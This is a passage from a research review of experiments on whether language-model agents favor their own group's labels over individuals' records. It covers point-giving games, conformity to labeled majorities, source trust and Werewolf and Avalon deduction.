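| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.62 | −7.71 | −15.33 |
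| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.80 | −8.83 | −17.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −8.85 | −17.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −0.24 | −7.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | −4.80 | −10.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −4.02 | −4.85 |

The last column shows that the 11 models and the four differ only in degree. Favoritism fell in every model, so the individuals' records had some effect even on GPT-4.1 mini. Haiku's result is near zero because those records canceled about seven points of favoritism, not because neither kind of evidence affected it. Opus had almost no favoritism to cancel.

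For models with scores near zero, the result depends on how the candidates are presented. When Chen displayed the candidates' labels, favoritism rose to about 0.5 on GPT-4.1 and 1.4 on GPT-4o, so both went back to preferring the stingy member of their own group. A change of wording might do the same, since it can shift results on the small and mid-sized models by about two points. The answer is therefore clear only for models with scores well away from zero.

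The test also can't show whether two stingy gifts would have been enough, since the outside candidate was stingy every time. Because the agent received the gifts, it could be responding to how it was treated rather than judging what kind of agent the candidate is. Testing a candidate who was generous to the agent but stingy to everyone else would separate those motives.

People also vary in how much they judge a person by the group. *Predicting Choice Behavior of Group Members* reports that the more strongly people see others as forming a group, the more they use knowledge of the group, relative to knowledge of the individual, to predict a member's choices. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* reports that in some experiments on implicit judgments, which researchers measure indirectly, information about the individual eliminated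 the effect of social category, while in others the effect remained partly or almost wholly intact. Chen's two camps look very much like groups because each favored its own members round after round, so the category had a good chance of outweighing the individual's record.

### Does one member's conduct change how the agent treats the rest?

In another experiment, Chen let the agents play ten ordinary rounds and then added five scripted ones in which a member of the agent's group cheated. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent's gifts to the cheater fell to zero. Its favoritism toward the group's other members changed by less than one point on 14 models.

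One member's good deed didn't make the agent more generous to the rest of the group either. Chen had expected the agent to give more to the other members after a tournament winner shared the prize with the group, but those gifts stayed within 0.15 points of their usual level on all but the two smallest models. Sharing did help the winner. On Terra, a winner who had cheated received nothing, while one who had cheated but shared the prize received 5.6 points. Chen concludes that one act changes a reputation, but agents learn a norm from repeated behavior. That is a sensible reading, because a single cheat is little evidence of how three other agents divide points.

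The label still softened the punishment. On the GPT-4 family, the mini models and o3, an in-group cheater received 1 to 4.3 points more than an outsider who had done the same thing. Psychologists have found the opposite in people, who judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than a misbehaving outsider (the black sheep effect). The group's opinion also mattered. Agents could give up one point to disavow the cheater publicly, and on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models 96% to 100% of them did. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3, even though these agents had exact information about what the cheater had done.

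Betrayal had much wider effects. For five rounds, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. Chen asked the agents to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they identified with each group. The in-group rating minus the out-group rating fell by 3 to 9 points and turned negative on every model. On 12 of the 15 models, gifts to members who had not taken part in the attacks collapsed too. The agents mostly kept the points instead of giving them to outsiders.

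The other members had a record of their own, because they had gone along with the persecution, so this may not be a case of blaming a whole group for the acts of two members. In the smaller societies, each group had only four agents, which leaves one member besides the victim and its two persecutors. An agent that gives nothing to that member may be responding only to that member's silence, without judging the group. Gifts to a newcomer with the in-group label would better measure whether the blame had spread.

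### What repairs the damage?

After the betrayal, Chen tried four continuations: the persecutors apologized, they returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. Fifteen rounds later, Terra's favoritism toward its own group was 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the return of the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. The reprimand also raised stated identification the most on 14 of the 15 models. On GPT-4.1, it raised the score from −2.3 to 0.3, while an apology and the return of the points each raised it from −2.2 to −0.9.

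Chen argues that agents respond to the group's norm, which the group states when it issues a reprimand. But agents could also be responding to individual records, since the members who deliver the reprimand improve theirs by no longer going along with the persecution. Both explanations predict that gifts to those members will recover. With the stronger models, the victim still gave the persecutors about zero, whatever the repair, so the agents could forgive a group without forgiving the individuals who had persecuted them.

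There is good reason not to trust an apology too much. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma round, let each decide whether to apologize, and then recorded their next moves. After defecting against a cooperator, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated next in 73% of the trials in which it apologized and 41% of those in which it didn't, so its apology was evidence of what it would do. Mistral Large 3 cooperated after only 48% of its apologies for the same offense. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated at least 96% of the time after apologizing, but they apologized for nearly every defection, so a partner who knew the model would have learned little from the apology. Their partners, which were copies of the same model, returned the cooperation only 66% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

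### Changing groups

Chen also offered agents in societies of three groups a free move to another group. Agents on eight OpenAI models accepted none of 2,304 offers, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%, even though some of the groups were visibly richer. An invitation from the richest other group moved every GPT-4o mini agent and 93% of GPT-4o agents, but at most 3% of agents on six models that included Terra, Luna and o3.

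After a scripted move, the agents treated strangers according to the new label, but they differed in how they treated partners they already knew. Luna, o3, Astra, GPT-5.4 and Sol kept rewarding members of the old group who had been good to them, with Luna favoring them by 3.6 points. Terra, o4-mini and the GPT-4 family gave their points to the new group, with Terra favoring it by 6.0 points.

Terra's result is surprising because it had followed the individuals' records almost completely when a stingy member faced a generous outsider. It can evidently track who treated it well, but it gave that information much less weight once its own label changed. A model that follows an individual's record in one test may therefore not do so in another.

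### What agents say and what they pay for

The agents' stated preferences did not always match how they gave out points. Between 79% and 89% of the agents on Terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 said they still preferred their old group while giving to the new one. After a betrayal, agents on GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano said they wanted to leave their group but kept giving to it.

Chen checked these statements by making agents give up points if they left. In one experiment, the out-group persecuted the agent's whole group, a neutral third team was available, and an agent that moved lost 3 of its 10 points. On GPT-4.1 and Astra, no agent had said it would leave, but every agent gave up the points and left. Most of the agents that left, on any model, joined the neutral team. The option to leave doesn't explain this by itself, because on 13 of the 15 models no agent gave up points to leave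 when nobody had persecuted it.

Other research has found similar gaps between what models say about themselves and what they do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions barely tracked human ratings of their behavior. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time. Chen's questionnaire results therefore deserve less weight than the allocations. The betrayal finding is fairly well supported, since both gifts and stated identification fell in most models. Results that appear only in the questionnaire, such as pride in a successful member, are much weaker evidence of how an agent will act.

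### Shared beliefs against shared race

Chen's candidates differed in how they had treated the agent, while those in *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) differed in opinion and race. The study recreated Rokeach and Mezei's 1966 experiment, which tested Rokeach's theory that shared belief outweighs race. An agent discussed a topic with four others, two of its own race and two of another, and one in each pair agreed with it. The agent then picked two of the four to have coffee or work with.

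Four candidates make six possible pairs, so an agent choosing at random would pick the two who agreed with it 17% of the time. Averaged over all settings, GPT-3.5 chose that pair 93% of the time, Qwen 2.5 67% and Llama 3 66%. People in the original experiment chose it 20% to 40% of the time when picking company for coffee on campus, and 58% to 62% of the time when picking coworkers while applying for jobs. Borah and colleagues describe the models' preference as an amplified version of the human one. That is clearly true of GPT-3.5, but the averages for Qwen and Llama are only a little above the human figures for choosing coworkers.

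The pair who agree with the agent are also of different races, so choosing them could also reflect a tendency to avoid looking prejudiced. That can't fully explain the result, because all three models still strongly preferred shared beliefs when Borah and colleagues replaced race with arbitrary groups. A more serious problem is that the prompts made opinion by far the most prominent difference between the candidates. They gave the agents almost no other information about one another, told every agent whether to agree or disagree, and had the choosing agent list who was on its side before it made its choice.

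An opinion is also a different kind of evidence from an act. An infiltrator can voice agreement as easily as give a false label, whereas Chen's generous outsider gave the agent points that it could have given to someone in its own group. The relevance of an opinion also depends on the decision. Agreement about the grading system may be a good reason to have coffee with someone, but it is weak evidence that they are reliable at work.

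Another experiment by Borah and colleagues set political agreement against a record of accuracy. Agents learned about several sources that differed in their politics and in how often they were right on an unrelated pattern-recognition task, then chose whose answer to see. In one pairing, the first source agreed with the agent on 80% of political questions but was right on the task half the time, while the second agreed on 20% but was right 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose the like-minded source 72% of the time, Qwen 83% and Llama 89%. The agents seem to have put political agreement ahead of accuracy on the task they were about to do. However, the sources were 60 percentage points apart in politics and only 30 in accuracy, so the political difference was easier to notice. A prompt encouraging accuracy reduced the figures to 67%, 65% and 88%, respectively.

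### Choosing a leader with names visible or hidden

Real groups usually provide more evidence than a list of opinions. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, had 748 people discuss a survival problem in groups of four and elect a leader, whose score on a later task affected everyone's pay. Half of each group were men. Some groups saw names and pronouns, while others saw only animal pseudonyms. The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 the participants' profiles and discussion transcripts, and had agents nominate themselves and vote.

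The researchers compared each elected leader with the group's best performer. The gap, as a share of the possible score, was as follows:

| | Names visible | Pseudonyms | Pseudonyms, no personal profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.5% | 10.7% | – |
| Gemini | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT | 8.0% | 9.5% | 10.3% |
| Claude | 2.0% | 4.2% | 6.1% |

People elected a man in 65% of the groups with visible names and 55% of those with pseudonyms. Gemini reproduced much of the human pattern, and with names visible it elected the same person as the people did 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. GPT's choices also matched the human ones more often than chance. Claude's did not, but the leaders it elected were closest to the best available. Claude elected men 57% of the time with visible names and 73% with pseudonyms. Qian and colleagues suggest that it uses visible demographic cues to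 correct for bias and can't do so without them.

Claude's small gap is less impressive than it looks because its agents' task scores were so similar that almost any choice was close to the best one. With names visible, a man and someone who wasn't a man tied for best in 82 of the 88 groups. The rise in male leaders, from 57% to 73%, doesn't depend on the scores, and it counts against the idea that hiding a label always makes a choice fairer. But the groups with and without pseudonyms contained different people having different conversations, and a difference this large in samples of this size would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

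The agents' agreement with the human voters also disappeared when the researchers removed all personal profiles, even though the agents still had the discussions. If the agents had judged leaders mainly by what each person said, some agreement should have survived. These models therefore seem to have relied heavily on stated demographics, though removing the profiles also removed the identities the agents were voting as.

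### Does capability explain the difference?

Chen writes that "capability decides" when the category and the individual conflict. The models that follow the group are small, and the strongest ones follow the individual, but capability alone would not produce the order in between. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as the middle option and Luna as the cheapest, yet Luna followed the individual's record slightly more than Sol did. All three are near the limit of the scale, which could hide a real difference. The limit can't explain why o4-mini (−4.22) followed the record more than GPT-5.1 (−2.81) or GPT-5.2 (−2.49), which are newer and larger.

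Reasoning before answering may matter more than size. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini specifically to reason, and both clearly followed the individual's record over the group's pattern. Chen ran every model at its default settings, so the models may have differed a great deal in how long they reasoned. Varying the reasoning effort of a single model would be a more direct test.

Training can change how models of about the same size respond to a partner's record. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) tested open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Standard instruction-tuned models were often reluctant to retaliate against a partner that defected, while reasoning models put too much weight on the immediate payoff. Reminding the models to maximize their total payoff over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more responsive to what their partner did, so they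 already had this ability without further training.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave models a user's demographic profile and measured how far their answers moved toward the average for the user's demographic group. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model stereotyped more. Giving the same kind of information in a dialogue instead of a profile partly reversed the effect.

Models also sometimes make poor use of a record they have. In *CoopEval* (2026), information about a partner's past conduct toward others was much less effective at sustaining cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. Longer histories tended to be even less effective, perhaps because the models handle them badly. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

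Chen's explanation is that small models can't keep track of individuals, but GPT-4.1 mini's results suggest that this is incomplete. With the labels hidden, the model had to look up each candidate's group in the log, on the same line that lists how many points that candidate gave. It therefore seems to have found the right entries, though adding up several gifts is harder than reading a group name. It may instead have been continuing its own past choices, which probably favored its group in this script too. When it read only its own choices, its favoritism was 5.07 points.

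Giving GPT-4.1 mini a one-line summary, such as "A3 gave you 1 of 10 on average", would help show why it favors a stingy member of its group over a generous outsider. If it then favored the outsider, it had been having trouble keeping track of how much each player gave. If it still favored the group member, it had the evidence and gave the group more weight.

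## Does a source's group label change what a model believes?

An agent can give its group extra points and still think the group's members are wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tests whether labels also affect which answers a model accepts. Models saw multiple-choice questions together with the answers of seven scripted participants, who all gave the same wrong letter with no argument. The 12 models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the nine tasks ranged from comparing lines drawn in text to science questions and logic puzzles. The conformity rate is the share of questions on which a model switched to the majority's wrong answer, counting only those it had answered correctly on its own.

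In the baseline, nobody had a label. In the other runs, the prompt stated the model's own group, and a label beside each answer showed the participant's group. The labels were arbitrary colors, model family names, or "AI assistant" and "human participant".

| Labels | No labels | In-group majority | Out-group majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
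| Model family | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average of the three | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| People, in an earlier study | 32% | 58% | 8% |

The colors produced the widest gap between the two majorities, although color is unrelated to who is likely to be right. Swapping the colors made almost no difference.

Soffer and colleagues take their human figures from a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, in which conformity changed by many more percentage points than it did in the models. But relative to the baseline, the out-group effects were similar. The color label cut the models' conformity by about two-thirds, and an out-group majority cut people's by three-quarters. The in-group increase was about a quarter in models and four-fifths in people. The people answered in public, so some may have gone along with their group without believing its answer.

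A majority labeled as human had about the same influence as an unlabeled one. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people, or that models already assume unlabeled participants in a study are human. A majority labeled entirely as AI increased conformity the most. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested preferred AI writing even without a label, but the participants in this study wrote only a single letter, so the label must have caused the increase.

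Model family does carry some information about accuracy, but a shared family is arguably a reason to give agreement less weight rather than more. Models from one family probably share many mistakes, so agreement among seven of them is weaker evidence than agreement among seven unrelated models.

The majority was always wrong, so distrusting the out-group made the models more accurate. The experiment can't show whether the models would also have rejected a correct out-group answer.

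### When one participant gets it right

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other participant gave the correct answer. In Soffer and colleagues' models, a single unlabeled dissenter made no significant difference (13.3% without one, 14.1% with one). With labels, the effect depended on the dissenter's group:

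| | No dissenter | In-group dissenter | Out-group dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group majority | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group majority | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| In-group majority, with reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Out-group majority, with reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

The 21.4% result is the strangest because the models chose the wrong answer more often, even though one more participant had given the correct answer and one fewer had given the wrong one.

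The models may have been continuing a pattern. If six Blues answer C and the only Green answers B, each label matches one answer, and a model labeled Blue can continue the pattern by answering C. If six Greens answer C and the only Blue answers B, continuing the pattern leads a Blue model to answer B, and conformity did fall in that case. A dissenter from the majority's own group breaks the pattern, and such dissenters had little effect. This explanation fits all four results in the first two rows, but results with safety labels suggest that it is incomplete.

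In the last two rows, the prompt asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Reasoning halved conformity to an unlabeled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also weakened the effect of the majority's group but did not eliminate it. Without reasoning, the models were 2.2 times as likely to follow an in-group majority as an out-group one, and with reasoning they were 1.4 times as likely (8.1% versus 5.6%). Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralized the group effect because neither of these rates differs significantly from 6.7%, but their direct comparison of the two majorities shows a difference of 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.7.

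### Safety labels

Soffer and colleagues also replaced the group labels with "safety-aligned system" and "unaligned system". They varied what the prompt told the model about itself, and the models again answered without reasoning:

| What the model was told about itself | Aligned majority | Aligned majority, unaligned dissenter | Unaligned majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is safety-aligned | 23.0% | 35.9% | 2.0% |
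| Nothing | 19.2% | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| It is unaligned | 14.9% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

The middle row shows the effect of the safety label without any shared membership. An aligned majority raised conformity from the usual 13.3% to 19.2%, and an unaligned one lowered it to 4.4%. Telling the model which group it belonged to strengthened or weakened this effect. A model told that it was unaligned followed other unaligned systems 11.6% of the time, up from 4.4%, but still followed aligned ones slightly more (14.9%). When the labels were "safety-audited" and "unaudited", models told that they were unaudited preferred the other group more clearly, following audited systems 22.9% of the time and unaudited ones 12.0%.

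Some distrust of an "unaligned" system is reasonable, since it might mislead others on purpose. But safety training is weak evidence of whether a system can answer a science question, and the models had no way to check the label.

The middle column is evidence against the pattern explanation. Even when the model was given no label of its own to match, an unaligned dissenter raised its conformity by about 10 points. When the model was labeled unaligned, completing the pattern would have meant agreeing with the dissenter, but conformity rose slightly. Perhaps one untrusted dissenter makes the trusted majority look more credible. That could also have happened with the colors, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 21.4% comes from continuing a pattern.

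### Similar and dissimilar personas

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also reject correct answers from outsiders. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as a software engineer who values evidence, and saw answers from two peers, only one of whom had a similar persona. No prompt declared a group, so "in-group" here means a peer with a similar persona.

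In the first test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o adopted the more similar peer's answer 4.3 percentage points more often than the other peer's when the two differed only slightly in similarity, and 20.8 points more often when they differed most. Over the same range, DeepSeek-V3's preference rose from 1.0 to 20.3 points, and Qwen3 8B's rose from zero to 35.5.

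Similarity mattered less when only one peer spoke. GPT-4o then adopted a wrong answer from a similar peer 38.3% of the time and from a dissimilar one 30.8% of the time. Qwen3 usually adopted the wrong answer from either, at rates of 75.5% and 72.6%. These gaps are 7.5 and 2.9 points, compared with averages of about 12 and 15 points in the two-peer test, if the researchers drew the personas evenly. Much of the favoritism therefore seems to come from having to choose between two peers, as it did in Chen's costless task.

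When one peer was right, its persona made a large difference. Compared with two wrong peers, a correct similar peer raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 11 to 34 points, while a correct dissimilar peer raised it by 2 to 11. On the same questions, a correct dissimilar peer changed DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by at most 2.4 points but raised Qwen3's by at least 21. Lei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignore correct answers from dissimilar peers, which fits DeepSeek-V3 well but is too strong for GPT-4o and would be wrong for Qwen3.

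A persona is also more informative than a color. In one of Lei and colleagues' examples, the similar peer is a data scientist and the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a technical question, the data scientist is more likely to be right, whoever is asking. The researchers drew the agents' personas from a large and varied collection, which should cancel some of this advantage, because an artist will sometimes face a similar artist and a dissimilar engineer. Keeping both peers fixed and changing only the agent's own persona would remove the problem completely.

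Lei and colleagues tried three prompts for reducing the bias in GPT-4o, and all three reduced it substantially. The simplest prompt, which told the agent to judge each answer on its factual correctness and not on who gave it, worked best. The next best made the agent list reasons each peer might be wrong and reasons it might be right. The third had the agent imagine comments from a logician and a skeptic. However, an agent that follows the simplest prompt literally would also disregard a source's good track record.

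### Why labels seem to matter more on hard questions

Across 57 subjects, Lei and colleagues found more favoritism where GPT-4o was less accurate on its own (a correlation of −0.70). They interpret this as the agent relying more on identity when it struggles. Soffer and colleagues likewise found that each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for other models. At the other extreme, models in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) judged a proposed answer that the prompt attributed either to the model itself or to another assistant. They rated "their own" answers about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale, but corrected every wrong answer under either label.

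A label could produce this pattern even if its influence is no stronger on hard questions. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to exam questions and sampled each model's answer hundreds of times. In three small reasoning models, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer (the natural logarithm of its odds) by roughly the same average amount whether the model had given that answer 10% or 90% of the time without the hint. A professor's hint had a larger effect than a friend's or a dog's, and the effects of those two were nearly the same.

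If an in-group label adds 1 to the log-odds of a wrong answer, the model's chance of choosing that answer rises to 73% if it started at 50%, but only to 2.7% if it started at 1%. The same bias therefore looks far larger when the model is unsure. Measuring favoritism in log-odds would show whether GPT-4o really relies more on identity when questions are hard.

### Labels against a record of accuracy

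The labeled peers in these experiments had no track record, so the results can't show whether a label would outweigh a peer's past behavior. The closest tests so far use labels such as "algorithm" and "human expert" instead of arbitrary group names.

The simplest way to describe a record is to state it. Guo and colleagues told two of their models how often a predictor was right on questions with four options. If the predictor is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule gives the change in the log-odds of the answer it suggests:

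$$\Delta=\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At $r=0.25$, the predictor does no better than chance, so its suggestion should not change the model's belief. At lower values, the model should move away from the suggestion. Both models moved toward it even when told in the prompt that the predictor was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the shift increased by only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B.

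The models did respond to some descriptions of the source. The average shift was at least 2 when the hint was attributed to the dog, but only about 0.44 when it was attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". If a model initially gave an answer 25% of the time, a shift of 2 would raise that to 71%, and a shift of 0.44 would raise it to 34%. When the hint stated that an answer was *not* correct, both models moved away from that answer. They could evidently use a direct denial, but did not infer one from a predictor's low accuracy. These are very small models, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

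In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed models the track records of a human expert and an algorithm on tasks such as diagnosing heart disease. Each prompt listed ten predictions from each source, along with the actual outcomes. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then bet $100 on which source would get the next case right.

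The researchers tested eight models in mid-2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and six newer ones in January 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their fitted statistical models imply the following chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
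| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models usually bet on the algorithm even when it had done no better than chance and the human had been right 90% of the time. When both predictors were algorithms with arbitrary names, the models showed no consistent preference between them, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

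A prior favoring algorithms could justify those bets only if it were strong. Suppose a model's prior is that algorithms are right 80% of the time and experts 60%, with each estimate given the weight of $n$ earlier predictions. After the model sees the records, preferring the algorithm makes sense only if $0.8n+5$ exceeds $0.6n+9$. That requires $n$ to be greater than 20, so the label would have to count for more than twice as much as the ten predictions. The 2024 models also showed no sign of such a prior. When Bo and colleagues asked for trust ratings from 1 to 100 without showing any record, every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

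The ratings provide some evidence that the bets don't reflect favoritism toward other machines. The models rated an "LLM agent" as even less trustworthy than an "algorithm", although an LLM agent is closer to what they are. But the ratings and bets disagreed in this study, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

The newer models mostly followed the record. A small preference for algorithms may remain, but it was not quite statistically significant ($p=0.06$). The improvement suggests that the older models had trouble comparing the two records and relied on the label instead. The larger models of each period also did better. Similarly, in Chen's experiment, it was the smaller models that favored a stingy group member over a generous outsider. Borah and colleagues also tested older models, so their finding that models chose like-minded sources over more accurate ones may not hold for current models.

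Real agents seldom get such a tidy list of outcomes. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), the model sees earlier questions and its peers' answers, and has to work out who was right. The peers have no group labels. Zhou and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters each to answer new questions in this setting. In one test, one peer had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other wrong in all five, but their roles were reversed in the final round. A model that trusted the record should have copied the previously reliable peer's wrong answer. Yet Qwen 2.5's accuracy on math questions fell only from 73.0% to 62.2% when it saw just the peers' answers, and from 86.5% to 81.1% when it also saw their reasoning. Llama 3.2's accuracy rose when it saw just the answers and fell slightly when it also saw the reasoning. The published percentages all fit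 a test of 37 questions, so a drop of 10.8 points may be only four questions.

The small models seem to have judged the peers almost entirely by what they said in the current round. Zhou and colleagues got better results by having the model first read only the history and write a profile of each peer, then showing it the new question with the profiles. Leading models of the time identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. With the two-step method, reversing the roles cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40 points, which is strong evidence that it was using the record. It also shows the risk of relying on a record, because a peer that has earned trust can do more damage when it fails.

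A description of a source can reasonably change how much a model trusts it, even when the source's record stays the same. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gave models the same twenty-week log of an informant's forecasts and varied only whether the informant credited a measuring post or a river spirit. The models trusted the informant's claims about natural causes less when the informant credited the spirit. This can be reasonable because someone who misunderstands why their forecasts worked is less likely to be right about other things. But Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek also trusted the informant less for crediting the spirit than for making a secular appeal to intuition, so they were reacting partly to the spiritual content itself.

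## Can models tell allies from enemies when players may lie?

In most of the experiments so far, the labels were true or the models had no particular reason to doubt them. In a hidden-role game, each player's team is secret, and some players win by lying about which side they are on.

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and know one another, while most villagers know only their own role. The wolves kill someone each night, and each day the survivors argue and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they eliminate every wolf. In Avalon, players take turns proposing a team for a quest, and everyone votes on the proposal. Members of an approved team then secretly vote for the quest to succeed or fail, and one vote to fail is usually enough. The good players are the majority and win after three successful quests, while the evil players win after three failures.

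Players declare labels for themselves with claims such as "I'm good" and for others with accusations. Votes, quest results and the rest of the conversation are behavioral evidence.

Researchers use these games to test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want. Older tests mostly ask fixed questions about short stories, such as where a character who missed an event will look for an object. The model isn't part of the story, so no character tries to fool it. In a game, the model has to work out what a speaker knows and why they are talking, and the speaker may be lying to it. The games aren't pure tests of theory of mind, because a player can deduce some roles by counting alone, and winning also depends on teammates and luck.

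### Accusations from trusted and distrusted players

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of luck in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* by measuring beliefs instead of wins. They had language models play 200 seven-player games of Werewolf, each with two wolves, and collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. A model then took the place of a surviving player on the village side and was given only what that player knew. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf), read the message, and reported how far its view of each had moved. The researchers tested 29 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with 1 to 120 billion parameters. They ran some models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

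Before reading the message, the models rated real wolves as more suspicious than real villagers. The difference was 0.80 points for models with up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 points for those above 10 billion. Both differences are modest on a scale that spans six points.

After a direct accusation, the models' suspicion of the accused rose by 0.98 points on average if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if it was a wolf. Their suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.51 points for a villager and 0.34 for a wolf. A wolf could therefore make itself look more innocent by accusing someone.

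The effect depended heavily on whether the model already trusted the accuser (a rating of −2 or −3) or distrusted it (+2 or +3):

| Models | Accused, after a trusted villager's message | Accused, after a trusted wolf's message | Accused, after a distrusted wolf's message | Distrusted wolf itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.30 | −0.56 |
| 5 to 9 billion | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.26 | −0.71 |
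| 10 to 29 billion | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 30 billion or more | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| All 40 open configurations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.62 | 0.87 |

An accusation from a trusted wolf raised suspicion of the accused player about as much as one from a trusted villager (0.96 against 0.94). Yang and colleagues conclude that the models accept a trusted player's accusation without considering that the player may be mistaken or lying. But the models' mistake came earlier, when they decided to trust a wolf. Even a good reasoner would respond equally to accusers it trusted equally, unless the messages themselves showed who was lying.

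That mistake is harmful. Yang and colleagues also report the average shifts separately for true and false accusations, so we can estimate how common each was. About three-quarters of trusted villagers' accusations named a real wolf, compared with about a tenth of those by trusted wolves.

Wolves know one another and seldom accuse each other, so an accusation from a known wolf should count as evidence that the accused is a villager rather than simply be ignored. The smallest models instead became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the wolf they had distrusted. The largest open models became slightly less suspicious of the accused and clearly more suspicious of the accuser.

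The closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better, though they took part only in a preliminary test. They separated wolves from villagers by 2.01 points and counted a distrusted wolf's accusation strongly against the wolf. They still followed wolves they trusted. Their skepticism also has a drawback, because when they wrongly distrusted a villager, they became less suspicious of the player the villager accused (−0.46).

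The prompts showed each model its own earlier ratings, which may have anchored its answers. A seven-point scale also can't show whether a one-point shift is too large. Asking for probabilities instead would allow a comparison with Bayes' rule.

### What a failed quest reveals

A quest result is much harder to fake than an accusation. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players, two of them evil. Each evil player on a team has a 0.7 probability of trying to make the quest fail. Alice and Bob go on the first quest, and it fails.

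Beforehand, the ten possible pairs of evil players were equally likely, so everyone had a 40% chance of being evil. The failure rules out the three pairs that include neither Alice nor Bob. If both are evil, the quest fails with probability $1-0.3^2=0.91$. For each of the six pairs that include just one of them, it fails with probability 0.7. Three of those six include Alice, so

$$P(\text{Alice is evil}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{0.91+3\times0.7}{0.91+6\times0.7}=\frac{3.01}{5.11}\approx59\%.$$

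The chance that each of the three players who stayed behind is evil falls to 27%. Carol and Dave then go on the second quest, and it fails too. Each team must have included an evil player, and there are only two, so Eve, who was on neither team, is certainly good, and nothing anyone says about her should change that. Each of the other four has a 50% chance of being evil.

The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to deduce that Eve must be good. Larger models solved the puzzle but struggled in longer games with more conversation. Rahimirad and colleagues therefore moved the inference out of the language model.

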